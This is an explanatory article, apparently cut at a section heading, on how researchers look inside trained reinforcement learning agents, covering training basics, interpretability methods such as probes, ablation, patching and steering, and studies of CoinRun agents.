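# What looking inside trained reinforcement learning agents reveals about neural networks

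## Trained agents and why researchers look inside them

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that led to more of it. In deep reinforcement learning the program is a neural network, and such networks have learned to play Atari games from raw pixels, to master Go and to control robots. A small research field studies what these networks compute when choosing an action, which is a separate question from how well they play. Its researchers examine trained networks to find out, for example, whether a maze-solver stores the location of the exit, or whether a puzzle-player selects a sequence of moves before making the first one.

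### How training produces an agent

An agent is a system that observes and acts on its environment, which is everything outside the agent, such as a game, a maze or a simulated house. At each time step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment then changes and returns a new observation and a reward. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an online course in reinforcement learning, distinguishes the state, a complete description of the world, from the observation, which may leave some of it out. For example, a chess program observes the whole board, while a robot in a house sees only one room. Training aims for a high return, the sum of the rewards over one run of the task. Many methods reduce later rewards using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^t.

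The policy is the function that turns observations into actions, and here it is a neural network. For a game with four moves, the network's last layer produces four numbers called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities: p_j = exp(x_j) / Σ_i exp(x_i). Logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give probabilities of about 61, 22, 8 and 8 per cent. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, so they change with each observation. Its weights, the multipliers that connect one layer's activations to the next, stay fixed once training ends.

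OpenAI's *Part 3* derives the simplest way of setting those weights, the policy gradient. The weights start out random, so the first actions are close to random too. The programmer lets the network play a batch of episodes and records every action and reward. For each action taken, calculus gives the direction in which to nudge every weight so that this action becomes more probable in that situation. The training program multiplies the nudge by the reward that followed, averages over the batch and takes a small step:

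θ ← θ + α · mean[ Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · R_t ]

Here θ stands for all the weights, α for the step size, π_θ for the policy and R_t for the reward collected after step *t*. Most implementations first estimate the return expected from the state, called its value, and subtract it from R_t, so that an action gets credit only if it turns out better than expected. Q-learning, another family of methods, trains a network to estimate the return that follows each possible action and then takes the action with the highest estimate.

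Neither recipe includes goals, maps or plans. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

### Model-free and model-based agents

OpenAI's *Part 2* defines a model of the environment as a function that predicts state transitions and rewards. A model-based agent has such a model, either supplied by its programmers or learned from experience, and can use it to try out actions before committing to any. A famous example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which searches through possible continuations and trains its network towards the moves that the search selects. A model-free agent has no model of the environment, and its network maps observations directly to actions. Murphy (2024), in the book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that model-free methods may need a great many interactions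 with the environment before they find a good policy. Learned models are also risky, since an agent can learn to exploit the model's errors and then perform badly in the real environment.

The label "model-free" describes how engineers built and trained an agent, but not what its weights came to contain. If predicting the consequences of actions helps an agent earn reward, training might produce a network that makes such predictions, even though no engineer built in a predictor. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained model-free agents to forage in a simulated landscape. The agents first explored and later returned by direct routes to places where they had found food. This behavior looks like planning, but only examining the network can settle whether anything inside it counts as planning.

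### Channels and hidden states

A hypothetical agent in a room of five by five squares, one of which has a lamp, can illustrate the parts of such a network. At each step the agent moves one square north, south, east or west, and it earns a reward when it reaches the lamp. Its observation always shows its own square, but it shows the lamp only at the first step, when the lamp is lit.

A convolutional network suits this room because it keeps its activations in grids of the same shape as the room. Each grid is called a channel, and a layer typically has dozens of them. To compute the number at one square of a channel, the network takes the three-by-three neighbourhood of that square in the previous layer and multiplies the values there by a small block of weights called a kernel. It applies the same kernel at every square. A researcher can read a channel like a map because its squares line up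 with the room's. For example, after the first step one channel might contain 0.9 at the lamp's square and zero at the other 24.

When the lamp goes dark, a network that processes each observation afresh loses that number. A recurrent network carries some activations over from one time step to the next. These activations make up its hidden state, which in Murphy's account implicitly summarises the past observations. In a convolutional recurrent network, the hidden state is itself a stack of channels, so the 0.9 can stay where it is. Other recurrent networks lack this layout. The hidden state of the foraging agents is a plain list of 512 numbers, and a researcher cannot tell from their order which ones concern location.

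### A black box with readable weights

Anyone who has the file of a trained network can read every weight in it, and the arithmetic that combines the weights is simple. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) examines agents that each have four convolutional layers and a recurrent layer of 256 units, which works out at a little over a million weights. But the weights aren't labelled, a single unit may respond to several unrelated things, and each decision depends on a very large number of weights at once. This is why people call a network a black box even when they have full access to it. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues that a researcher can know all of a system's low-level details and still lack a satisfying explanation of how it works.

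Two networks with identical behaviour may run on quite different computations, and the difference shows only when circumstances change, so researchers cannot rely on behaviour alone. Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent that beat the built-in opponent in Pong more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. They then blurred small patches of the screen one by one and measured how much each blur changed the agent's logits. While the agent was lining up its shot, its output depended on almost nothing except its own paddle, and hardly even on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploits a fully predictable opponent, and that it was not robust. The blurring result makes the luring explanation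 hard to maintain, though heat maps of this kind deserve some caution. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an overview of the field, cites later work in which they misled researchers, and recommends using them to form hypotheses that other methods then test.

Researchers also study agents to answer broader questions. Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems from around the start of 2023, asks how far agents learn to model their environment and how far they are "just being a big bundle of learned heuristics". It also asks whether agents represent goals internally and form plans. Nanda's motive is partly safety. A system trained to find creative ways of earning reward might come to pursue aims its makers never intended, and arguments about that possibility had rested mostly on speculation and observed behaviour. Barez and colleagues add that a network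 trained on chess or Go may have discovered things about the game that no person knows, and that a researcher who can interpret the network can learn them.

### What a simulated world offers the experimenter

Researchers can easily generate new simulated worlds for an agent, and they know each one exactly because the program that draws a maze, for example, also stores the position of every wall. Simmons-Edler and colleagues relied on this exact knowledge in ForageWorld, their simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares, in which the agent sees only a 9-by-11 window at a time. They recorded the agent's hidden state and true position at every time step, so they could check what information about position the hidden state contained. They also froze the weights during these tests, so any change in behaviour within an episode had to come from the hidden state rather than from further training.

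The experimenter can also move one object, leave everything else unchanged and run the episode again. Nanda recommends starting with pairs like this, where nearly identical inputs lead the agent to different actions. Most of what the network does is then the same in both runs, so researchers can focus on the activations that differ.

In a simulation, a researcher can record every unit of an agent's network, silence any of them and restore it a moment later. Neuroscientists have much less access to brains. Recordings of nearly every neuron at once exist only for very small animals such as the worm *C. elegans*, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that complete wiring diagrams of anything larger have only recently become feasible. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that an animal's neurons may fire differently when an identical trial is repeated. In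 an artificial network, the experimenter controls the amount of randomness. Researchers therefore can't blame poor recordings when a theory of a network fails.

The advantage has limits. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* suggests that some functions may be harder to locate in one part of an artificial network than in one part of a brain. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think that machine-learning researchers adopted neuroscience's methods for analysing neural activity but neglected its careful study of behaviour, although neural activity alone often fails to explain a computation.

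### Four strengths of claim

Findings about the inside of an agent differ a good deal in how much they establish, and it helps to think of a ladder with four rungs:

1. Behaviour suggests that the network contains a certain structure.
2. A researcher can decode the structure from the activations.
3. Changing the structure changes behaviour as predicted.
4. The weights explain how the network computes it.

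Barez and colleagues similarly order methods from correlation to cause. They stress that, near the causal end, finding an intervention that changes behaviour is a much weaker result than precisely identifying a mechanism. Researchers can reach all four rungs with the agent in the lamp room.

Suppose the agent reaches the lamp in 97 of 100 new rooms, although the lamp is dark for nearly the whole walk. The agent may have stored the lamp's location, or it may have fixed a route during the first step, such as "three east, two north". Both explanations fit the behaviour equally well. To test them, the experimenter moves the agent to another corner halfway through the walk. If it still walks to the lamp, it isn't following a fixed route. A stored location is then the more likely explanation, but nobody has found one inside the network yet.

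To look for it, a researcher records the hidden state over thousands of steps and trains a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from activations, to identify the lamp's square. If the probe is right 95 per cent of the time in rooms it was not trained on, the hidden state contains information about where the lamp is. The network may still not use that information, because activations can carry traces of the input that no later layer uses. Or the probe may be relying on something that is only correlated with the lamp's position, such as the direction in which the agent has been walking.

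Next the researcher edits the hidden state mid-walk, changing the 0.9 at the lamp's square to zero and writing 0.9 into the opposite corner. The agent turns round and walks to the empty corner. If this works for whichever square the researcher picks, the network uses the channel as a record of where to go. The test is informative because it predicts exactly where the agent will go. Wiping the whole channel and seeing the agent perform worse would show much less, since damage to many parts of a network has that effect. Barez and colleagues therefore advise comparing such a deletion with the deletion of random parts of the same size.

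It remains to explain how a 0.9 in one square becomes a step to the east, and for that the researcher has to read the kernels. One kernel connects the lamp channel to itself from one pass of the network to the next. It has a weight of 1 in the centre and 0 in the other eight places, so it copies every number forward unchanged, and this is how the location survives the dark. Another kernel fills an "east" channel. It has a weight of one third in each of its three right-hand places and 0 elsewhere, and it applies to the lamp channel and the east channel together. Each square therefore receives a third of whatever stands in the three squares that touch it on the east side. With the lamp in row 2, column 4, the east channel looks like this after three passes:

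| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers fan out west from the lamp, covering only squares from which a step east brings the agent closer. Rotated copies of the kernel fill channels for north, south and west. The last layer compares the four channels at the agent's own square and raises the logit of the action with the largest number. An agent in row 4, column 1 steps east because the east channel contains 0.10 there and the other three contain zero. An explanation like this lets researchers predict how the agent will behave in untested rooms. In a much larger room, the fan would need more passes to reach the far wall and would grow fainter on the way,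 so the agent should start failing at long distances.

No real network is this tidy. Explanations from the weights usually cover one pathway and don't establish how many others contribute to the same behaviour. Researchers also don't always follow these steps in order. For example, a deletion experiment can show that a component matters before anyone knows what it encodes.

### From pictures to weights

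The earliest studies produced pictures. In their 2015 paper on a network that learned Atari games, Mnih and colleagues drew diagrams that place similar internal states close together, and in 2016 Zahavy and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected such a network's decisions. The blurring experiments of Greydanus and colleagues followed. At the end of 2018, *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* identified only a few papers devoted to understanding these agents. About four years later, Nanda named just two main attempts to reverse-engineer one: a 2020 study by Hilton and colleagues of an agent that plays the platform game CoinRun, and a 2022 study by McGrath and colleagues of human chess concepts in AlphaZero. Work then sped up, with Mini and colleagues locating a goal inside a maze-solving network in 2023 and Jenner and colleagues reporting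 look-ahead in a chess network in 2024. Also in 2024, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, studied an agent that plays this box-pushing puzzle and reported a representation that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead and influences what it does. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined that agent's kernels and worked out much of how it builds its plans. They describe the result as a partial reverse-engineering of a single network, with checks on four others trained from different random starting points.

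## Methods for looking inside an agent and what each can show

Researchers have about half a dozen methods for studying an agent at levels ranging from its behaviour to its weights. Most of these methods come from work on image classifiers and language models, and none covers every level. A common mistake is to draw conclusions one level closer to the weights than the method can support.

### Saliency maps

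A saliency map takes a trained network and one observation, usually a video-game frame, and shows as a heat map which parts of the frame most affect the network's output. Greydanus and colleagues produced such maps in their blurring experiments. Jacobian maps show how fast the logits change as each pixel changes. Object maps show how much the estimated return changes when a whole object, such as an enemy, is painted over with the background colour. All of these maps show which parts of the picture matter to a decision, but not what the network does with them. Barez and colleagues add that different kinds of map can disagree about the same decision, and that some kinds are insensitive to the network's weights.

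People have nevertheless used these maps to support claims about what agents have learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experimental evidence. Some were untestable. For example, it is hard to think of an observation that would count against the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

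They then tested three explanations of their own by changing the game instead of the pixels. ToyBox, a reimplementation of some Atari games, lets an experimenter move any object and then draws the frame as usual, so the network receives an ordinary picture. The agents played Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man.

In Breakout, the map lit up where the ball had opened a tunnel through the bricks. When the wall was shifted sideways, the bright spot faded if the tunnel moved left and grew stronger if it moved right. Mirroring the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern either. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, as the map seems to suggest, the bright spot should have moved with the tunnel.

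In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the agent's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide it along a familiar route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, randomised it, reset it to zero every few steps, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because the agent died early. But the brightness of the score over time stayed close to the original in every condition, and its correlation with the change in reward was only 0.04 to 0.27. The maps therefore didn't show how the score affected the agent's play.

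Enemies in Amidar also seemed to become brighter as they approached, as if the agent were watching for nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and brightness was weak and differed in sign from one enemy to the next. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlation was practically zero.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. Saliency maps therefore stay on the bottom rung of the ladder. The study covered only three cases, chosen because the maps looked interesting, so it doesn't show how often such readings are wrong, and none of the agents had a memory. The Breakout result also doesn't rule out that the agent aims at tunnels on the right-hand side, though nobody could have learned that from the original map.

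### Linear probes

A probe works on activations instead of pixels. To train one, the researcher labels each recorded activation vector h with the quantity of interest and fits a weight vector w and a constant b. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether the goal lies to the east, the standard formula is

logit = log( p / (1 − p) ) = w · h + b

where p is the probability that the property holds. With more than two possible answers, such as the 25 squares of the lamp room, w becomes a matrix with one row per answer, and the softmax function turns the resulting logits into probabilities. The researcher ends up with an accuracy on new examples and with w itself, a direction in the space of activations.

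High accuracy shows only that the information can be decoded from the network. Low accuracy is inconclusive too, because the network may store the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. A more powerful probe, such as a small neural network, may be able to read it, but it may also compute the answer from other information in the network. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to an algorithm the researcher chooses.

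### A network with two units

Information can be decodable from a unit that the network doesn't use, even in a network small enough to check by hand. Suppose unit u encodes the goal's direction, with 1 for east and −1 for west. Unit v copies u, but no other part of the network takes v as input. The logit for stepping east is 2u. The goal's direction can be decoded from either unit, but only u affects the agent's action.

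A researcher who doesn't know the wiring records both units and fits a probe. Since u and v are always equal, any two weights that add up to 1 reproduce the goal direction exactly, and collecting more data can't distinguish between them. Standard fitting methods penalise large weights, so they choose (0.5, 0.5), the pair with the smallest sum of squares. The probe then decodes the goal direction perfectly, but half its weight is on a unit that does nothing.

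The table shows several edits at a step when the goal lies east. Each edit takes place after v has copied u.

| Edit | u | v | Probe reading | Logit for east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Add the probe's vector (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Add a vector of equal length along u | 1.71 | 1 | 1.35 | 3.41 |
| Add a vector of equal length along v | 1 | 1.71 | 1.35 | 2 |
| Delete v | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
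| Delete u | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Replace u with its value when the goal lies west | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Adding the probe's vector raises the logit by 1.0, whereas adding a vector of the same length along u raises it by 1.41. A researcher who used only the probe's vector would correctly conclude that the goal direction affects behaviour, but would underestimate the effect by almost 30 per cent. With 99 idle copies instead of one, the probe's vector would have a tenth of the effect of a vector of the same length along u. Researchers have measured a gap of this kind between probes and channels in the Sokoban agent.

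Barez and colleagues describe a causal test for probes called amnesic probing, which removes whatever lies along the probe's direction:

h̃ = h − ( h · w / ‖w‖² ) w

Here, erasing the direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), and the logit falls from 2 to 0, so the network was relying on something in that direction. But the test erases both units at once, so we would have to edit one unit at a time to find out which of them the network uses.

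### Ablation and the microprocessor

Ablation estimates how much a trained network's performance depends on a component. The researcher runs the network normally, then again with the component's activations set to zero or to their average, and measures the difference in performance. In the table, deleting u lowers the logit by 2 points, while deleting v does not lower it.

A null result like the one for v doesn't establish that the network ignores the component. Barez and colleagues note that redundant pathways can preserve a behaviour after an ablation. For example, if a slightly different network fell back on v whenever u was zero, deleting either unit alone would change nothing, and both would look useless.

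A large effect from removing a part can also mislead researchers about what that part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles with a design that engineers know completely. In a simulation of all 3,510 transistors, they removed one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might wrongly conclude that some of those 385 are specific to Donkey Kong, when transistors actually make up adders and other simple parts that any program may use.

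Correlational methods did little better. The activity of some transistors tracked the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although the chip's known design gives them no direct role in setting it. A statistical summary of the whole chip's activity also contained components that matched its clock and its signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These signals are real, but finding them reaches only the decoding rung of the ladder and does little to explain how the chip processes information.

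How precisely an ablation can identify what part of an agent's network does depends on the tasks used to test the agent. If deleting a channel stops an agent from solving mazes but not from crossing open rooms, the channel might store the exit's location, or it might do something simpler that only mazes require, such as marking walls. Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions could have been more meaningful if they had been able to make the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. Researchers can often do something similar with agents by building levels that differ in only one respect.

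The comparison between chips and agents has limits. Engineers designed the chip, whereas training produced the agent's network, and the simulated chip started the games but never played them. Jonas and Kording also didn't try edits meant to produce a specific, predicted new behaviour. Patching and steering can test such predictions, which is their advantage over ablation.

### Activation patching and steering

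Activation patching uses two runs that differ in one respect, such as a maze with the goal in the east and the same maze with the goal in the west. The researcher stores the activations from the western run, starts the eastern run, and overwrites one component with its stored value. In the table this flips the logit from 2 to −2, exactly its value in the western run. Researchers often express the result as a fraction:

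recovery = ( M_patched − M_original ) / ( M_source − M_original )

M is the measured output, here the logit, and the source is the run that supplies the stored value. The recovery is 1 for u and 0 for v. In larger networks it can rise above 1 or fall below 0, and it becomes unstable when the two runs have nearly the same output. A finer version, path patching, replaces the value along only one connection, so the researcher can trace the route information takes.

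Like the edit to the lamp channel, patching tests a prediction of a specific new behaviour, so it reaches the causal rung. But it detects only differences between the two runs. If both runs use mazes with the same walls, patching a channel that stores the walls will have no effect, however much the agent depends on that channel.

Steering doesn't need a second run at the moment of the edit. The researcher adds a vector to the activations,

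h̃ = h + αv

where α sets the strength, and checks whether behaviour shifts in the expected direction. The vector v may come from a probe's weights, or from the average activation when the goal lies east minus the average when it lies west. In the two-unit network, that difference is (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2), which points the same way as the probe and wastes the same share of its length on the idle unit.

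Successful steering is also causal evidence, but Barez and colleagues call the method brittle. A direction that works on one task may fail on another, and an added vector may affect several features or produce the desired behaviour through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Neither steering nor patching explains how the network computes the value.

### The logit lens and sparse autoencoders

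In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total of activations. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes this total as "a shared communication channel" for the network's components. The logit lens takes the total after an early layer and feeds it directly to the network's final output step:

logits_ℓ = W_U h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the total after layer ℓ and W_U is the matrix that normally produces the output. The result is the output the network would give if it stopped there. Repeating this after every layer shows how the preferred answer develops, and researchers have used the method on a chess network to follow its choice of move.

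The lens assumes that early layers store information in the same format that the last step takes as input, which may be false. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, but it is trained to match the network's final output, so it can hide intermediate steps that don't resemble an answer. Both versions show only what can be decoded from a layer, since neither tests whether later layers use that information.

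Probes require the researcher to choose a property in advance, and sparse autoencoders don't. They take a large collection of unlabelled activation vectors and learn a long list of features, a few of which suffice to rebuild any one vector:

encoder: z = ReLU( W_in h + b_in )

decoder: ĥ = W_out z + b_out

loss: mean of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z holds the strength of each feature and is longer than h, perhaps 4,096 numbers for a layer of 512 units. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second adds up the feature strengths, which favours using few features. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Training could reduce the second term without using fewer features by shrinking every strength and lengthening the columns of W_out to compensate, so researchers usually fix the length of those columns at 1.

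To name a feature, the researcher looks at the situations in which it is most active, but the name may not be accurate. Barez and colleagues report that 10 to 50 per cent of the features in a poorly tuned autoencoder may almost never activate, and that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different seeds often share fewer than half of their features. Learned features are one possible way of dividing up the activations, and the network itself may not use them. In the two-unit network, for example, an autoencoder would merge u and v, because its training favours one feature that rebuilds both over two separate ones. A feature is therefore only a decoding result until someone deletes or amplifies it and finds the predicted change. Researchers have tried to do this in robot policies as well as language models.

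### Controls

Any of these methods can produce a high score that reveals little about the network. Suppose a probe reads the exit's position from a maze agent's activations with 95 per cent accuracy. If the exit is visible in the image, a probe on the raw pixels might do just as well, and the result would show only that the network hasn't discarded the information. The comparison is more informative when the current observation doesn't contain the answer. Once the lamp in the lamp room goes dark, the observation offers a probe little useful information beyond the agent's own position, so accurate decoding from the hidden state would be good evidence of memory.

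Another baseline is an untrained copy of the network, with its initial random weights. Random convolutional layers mix up the values in an image but largely preserve its layout, so a probe may recover the positions of objects from their output. Only the amount by which the probe does better on the trained network is evidence of learning. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, in which the researcher assigns random labels to the inputs and trains the same kind of probe to predict them. A probe that scores 90 per cent on the real labels and 85 per cent on the random ones succeeds mostly because it is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels.

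Researchers should test a probe on levels they didn't use to fit it. An agent's activations at consecutive steps of an episode are nearly identical, so if researchers shuffle all the steps together before splitting them into training and test sets, most test examples will closely match a training example. The probe could then succeed by recognising the level. Steering vectors should also be tested on levels that weren't used to compute them.

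Steering vectors are usually compared with random vectors of the same length, added at the same place. The result depends heavily on the number of units. In the two-unit network, a random vector of length 0.71 changes the logit by 0.90 on average, only slightly less than the 1.0 from the probe's vector. In a layer of 512 units of which the network reads only one, a random vector of that length would change the logit by about 0.05 on average. In a large layer, a vector can therefore easily have a larger effect than random ones while pointing mostly at units that don't affect the output.

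The most awkward problem is that an edit may push activations outside their normal range. Zhao lists such interventions among the main limitations of work on mechanisms, and Atrey and colleagues raise a similar objection to saliency maps, since a network's response to a smudged frame "may not be well-defined". For example, the small network could have a third unit that computes max(0, u − v − 0.5) and raises the logit for stepping north. In normal play u equals v, so this unit is always zero. Steering u to 1.71 while v stays at 1 turns it on, and the agent may start drifting north because of a unit that plays no part in how it normally chooses its way.

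Patching reduces the problem because every value it inserts comes from a real run, but it doesn't remove it. For example, inserting u = 1 into a run where v = −1 creates a combination that never occurs naturally, and the third unit jumps to 1.5. To guard against this, researchers can compare the edited activations with the range they recorded in normal play, check that small edits have proportionally small effects, and edit together the units that normally move together.

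### Surrogate policies

It is also possible to leave the network closed and train something more readable to imitate it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, do this with a method called VIPER, which turns a policy into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The network plays first, and VIPER records each state along with the network's action and fits a tree to these examples. The tree then plays, and inevitably wanders into states that the network would have avoided. VIPER looks up what the network would do there, adds those examples and fits a new tree. It also samples each state in proportion to

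V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

which is the difference between the network's expected return and the return after the worst possible action. A small tree therefore concentrates on states where a mistake is costly.

In Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score of 21. An older method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because programs can prove properties of them. Measuring how far a game state can change before the tree's action changes took under 3 seconds per state. For a neural network, a standard verification tool took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the same five states and ran out of time on the fifth.

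The trees are less useful as explanations of the network. The Pong network reads images, whereas the tree receives ready-made quantities such as the ball's position and velocity, so it leaves out everything the network does to find the ball. In a simpler version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, a 31-node tree also played perfectly in tests. A prover then found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. The original network did not have this failure, so the two policies differed despite their equal scores. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a person also cannot work through a deep VIPER tree unaided, though they can always trace the rules behind one decision.

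For recurrent networks, *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) proposes a surrogate that stays closer to the original. The method records the network's hidden states and its internal features of each observation, then trains two autoencoders to compress them into short codes whose entries take only three values. It inserts the autoencoders into the network, so that all information from one time step to the next passes through a code. Performance often stays very close to that of the original network. Each distinct hidden-state code is then a state of a Moore machine, which *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) defines as a finite set of labelled states with a rule that gives the next state for each observation. Because these states come from the network's own activations, the machine can show what the network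 distinguishes in memory. Its transition table lists which state follows which, but doesn't explain how the weights produce these transitions.

Logic rules are a third kind of surrogate. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) use a learning program to find rules that describe an agent's recorded behaviour in terms of actions and features defined by the user. For the lamp room, one rule might be "step east if the lamp's column is greater than the agent's". They measure how well the rules for each action match what the agent does, how much each feature contributes, and how far two sets of rules differ. Tracking these measures through training revealed changes in particular actions that the total return did not show, and comparing agents revealed coordination and specialisation. The rules can use only the features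 that the user has defined, whatever the network represents.

A close match between a surrogate and an agent is still evidence about behaviour. A second two-unit network, in which the logit is 2v and only v reads u, would choose the same action as the original on every input, so a decision tree or a set of rules would be identical for both. Even a finite-state machine would be the same, because the units hold the same values in the two networks. Only editing one of the units would reveal which one the network reads.

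## Objects and goals in agents that play CoinRun and solve mazes

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs from left to right past enemies, buzzsaws and lava, and earns its only reward by touching a coin at the far end. A program generates a new layout for every level. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained a convolutional network on this game for about 2 billion time steps and then examined which objects it detected. The network has no memory and computes action probabilities and a value from a single 64-by-64-pixel image. The value here is roughly the estimated chance of finishing the level. The trained network fails about 1 level in 200.

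### Finding objects and editing them out

Most of the analysis concerns the third of the network's five convolutional layers, because the features in the other layers were much harder to interpret. Hilton and colleagues first measured how much each activation in that layer contributes to the value. An ordinary gradient gives only the sensitivity at the current activations. They therefore used integrated gradients, a method that scales the whole layer up from zero to its actual activations and averages the gradient along the way:

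attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

Here a is the layer's activations, F is the rest of the network, which computes the value from a, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The entries of the result add up to F(a) − F(0), so the method divides the value, minus the fixed baseline F(0), among the activations.

They then compressed the attributions from a few thousand observations into a small number of channel combinations, most of them close to a single channel. To name each combination, they looked at the patches of screen where it was most active. One responded to buzzsaws, another to coins, another to enemies moving left. These features helped explain some errors. In one frame, the value jumped from 95 to 98 per cent because the network wrongly detected a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. In another, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the network wrongly detected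 the agent's crouching figure as a buzzsaw.

Names chosen by eye need testing, so Hilton and colleagues tried to blind the agent to two of the features by editing the weights. They erased each feature's direction as amnesic probing does, but built the erasure into the next layer's kernels, which made it a permanent part of the network. They ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure:

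| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to miss buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to miss enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mostly affected the intended obstacle. The smaller rise for enemies moving right may come from enemies that turn round. The edits provide specific causal evidence, but they did not blind the network completely. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original network failed 32.20 per cent of levels by hitting one. The edit therefore produced only about 39 per cent of the extra failures that full blindness would cause. Repeated editing raised this to about 50 per cent at most before other abilities suffered, so the network must have another way of detecting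 buzzsaws.

### The diversity hypothesis

The readable features in this network correspond to objects, and the levels differ in how their objects are arranged. Earlier layers seemed to contain memorised colour patterns, and later layers mixed several objects together in ways that were hard to decipher. This led Hilton and colleagues to propose the diversity hypothesis, that a network will usually develop readable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, if its training data varies enough at that level, and usually won't otherwise. Their reasoning is that an agent trained on a hundred levels can memorise them, using irrelevant background details to work out how far away the end is, whereas an agent trained on a hundred thousand does better to detect coins and buzzsaws wherever they appear.

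To test the idea, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two networks for each. Two researchers then judged how interpretable each network's features were, without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table shows the averaged results.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
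| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is strong, but the ratings behind it are not very reliable. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75 per cent interpretable. The raters could partly guess how many levels a network was trained on from how smoothly the value rose, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

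*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, provides later, indirect evidence about the hypothesis. It examines an agent that collects coloured keys and a gem in a maze game called Heist. The agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels, but its later convolutional layers had no separate channels for the different objects, so diverse layouts evidently don't guarantee one readable channel per object. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the first layer did contain channels that detect particular objects, and there was no comparison agent trained on a few levels.

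### Goal misgeneralisation

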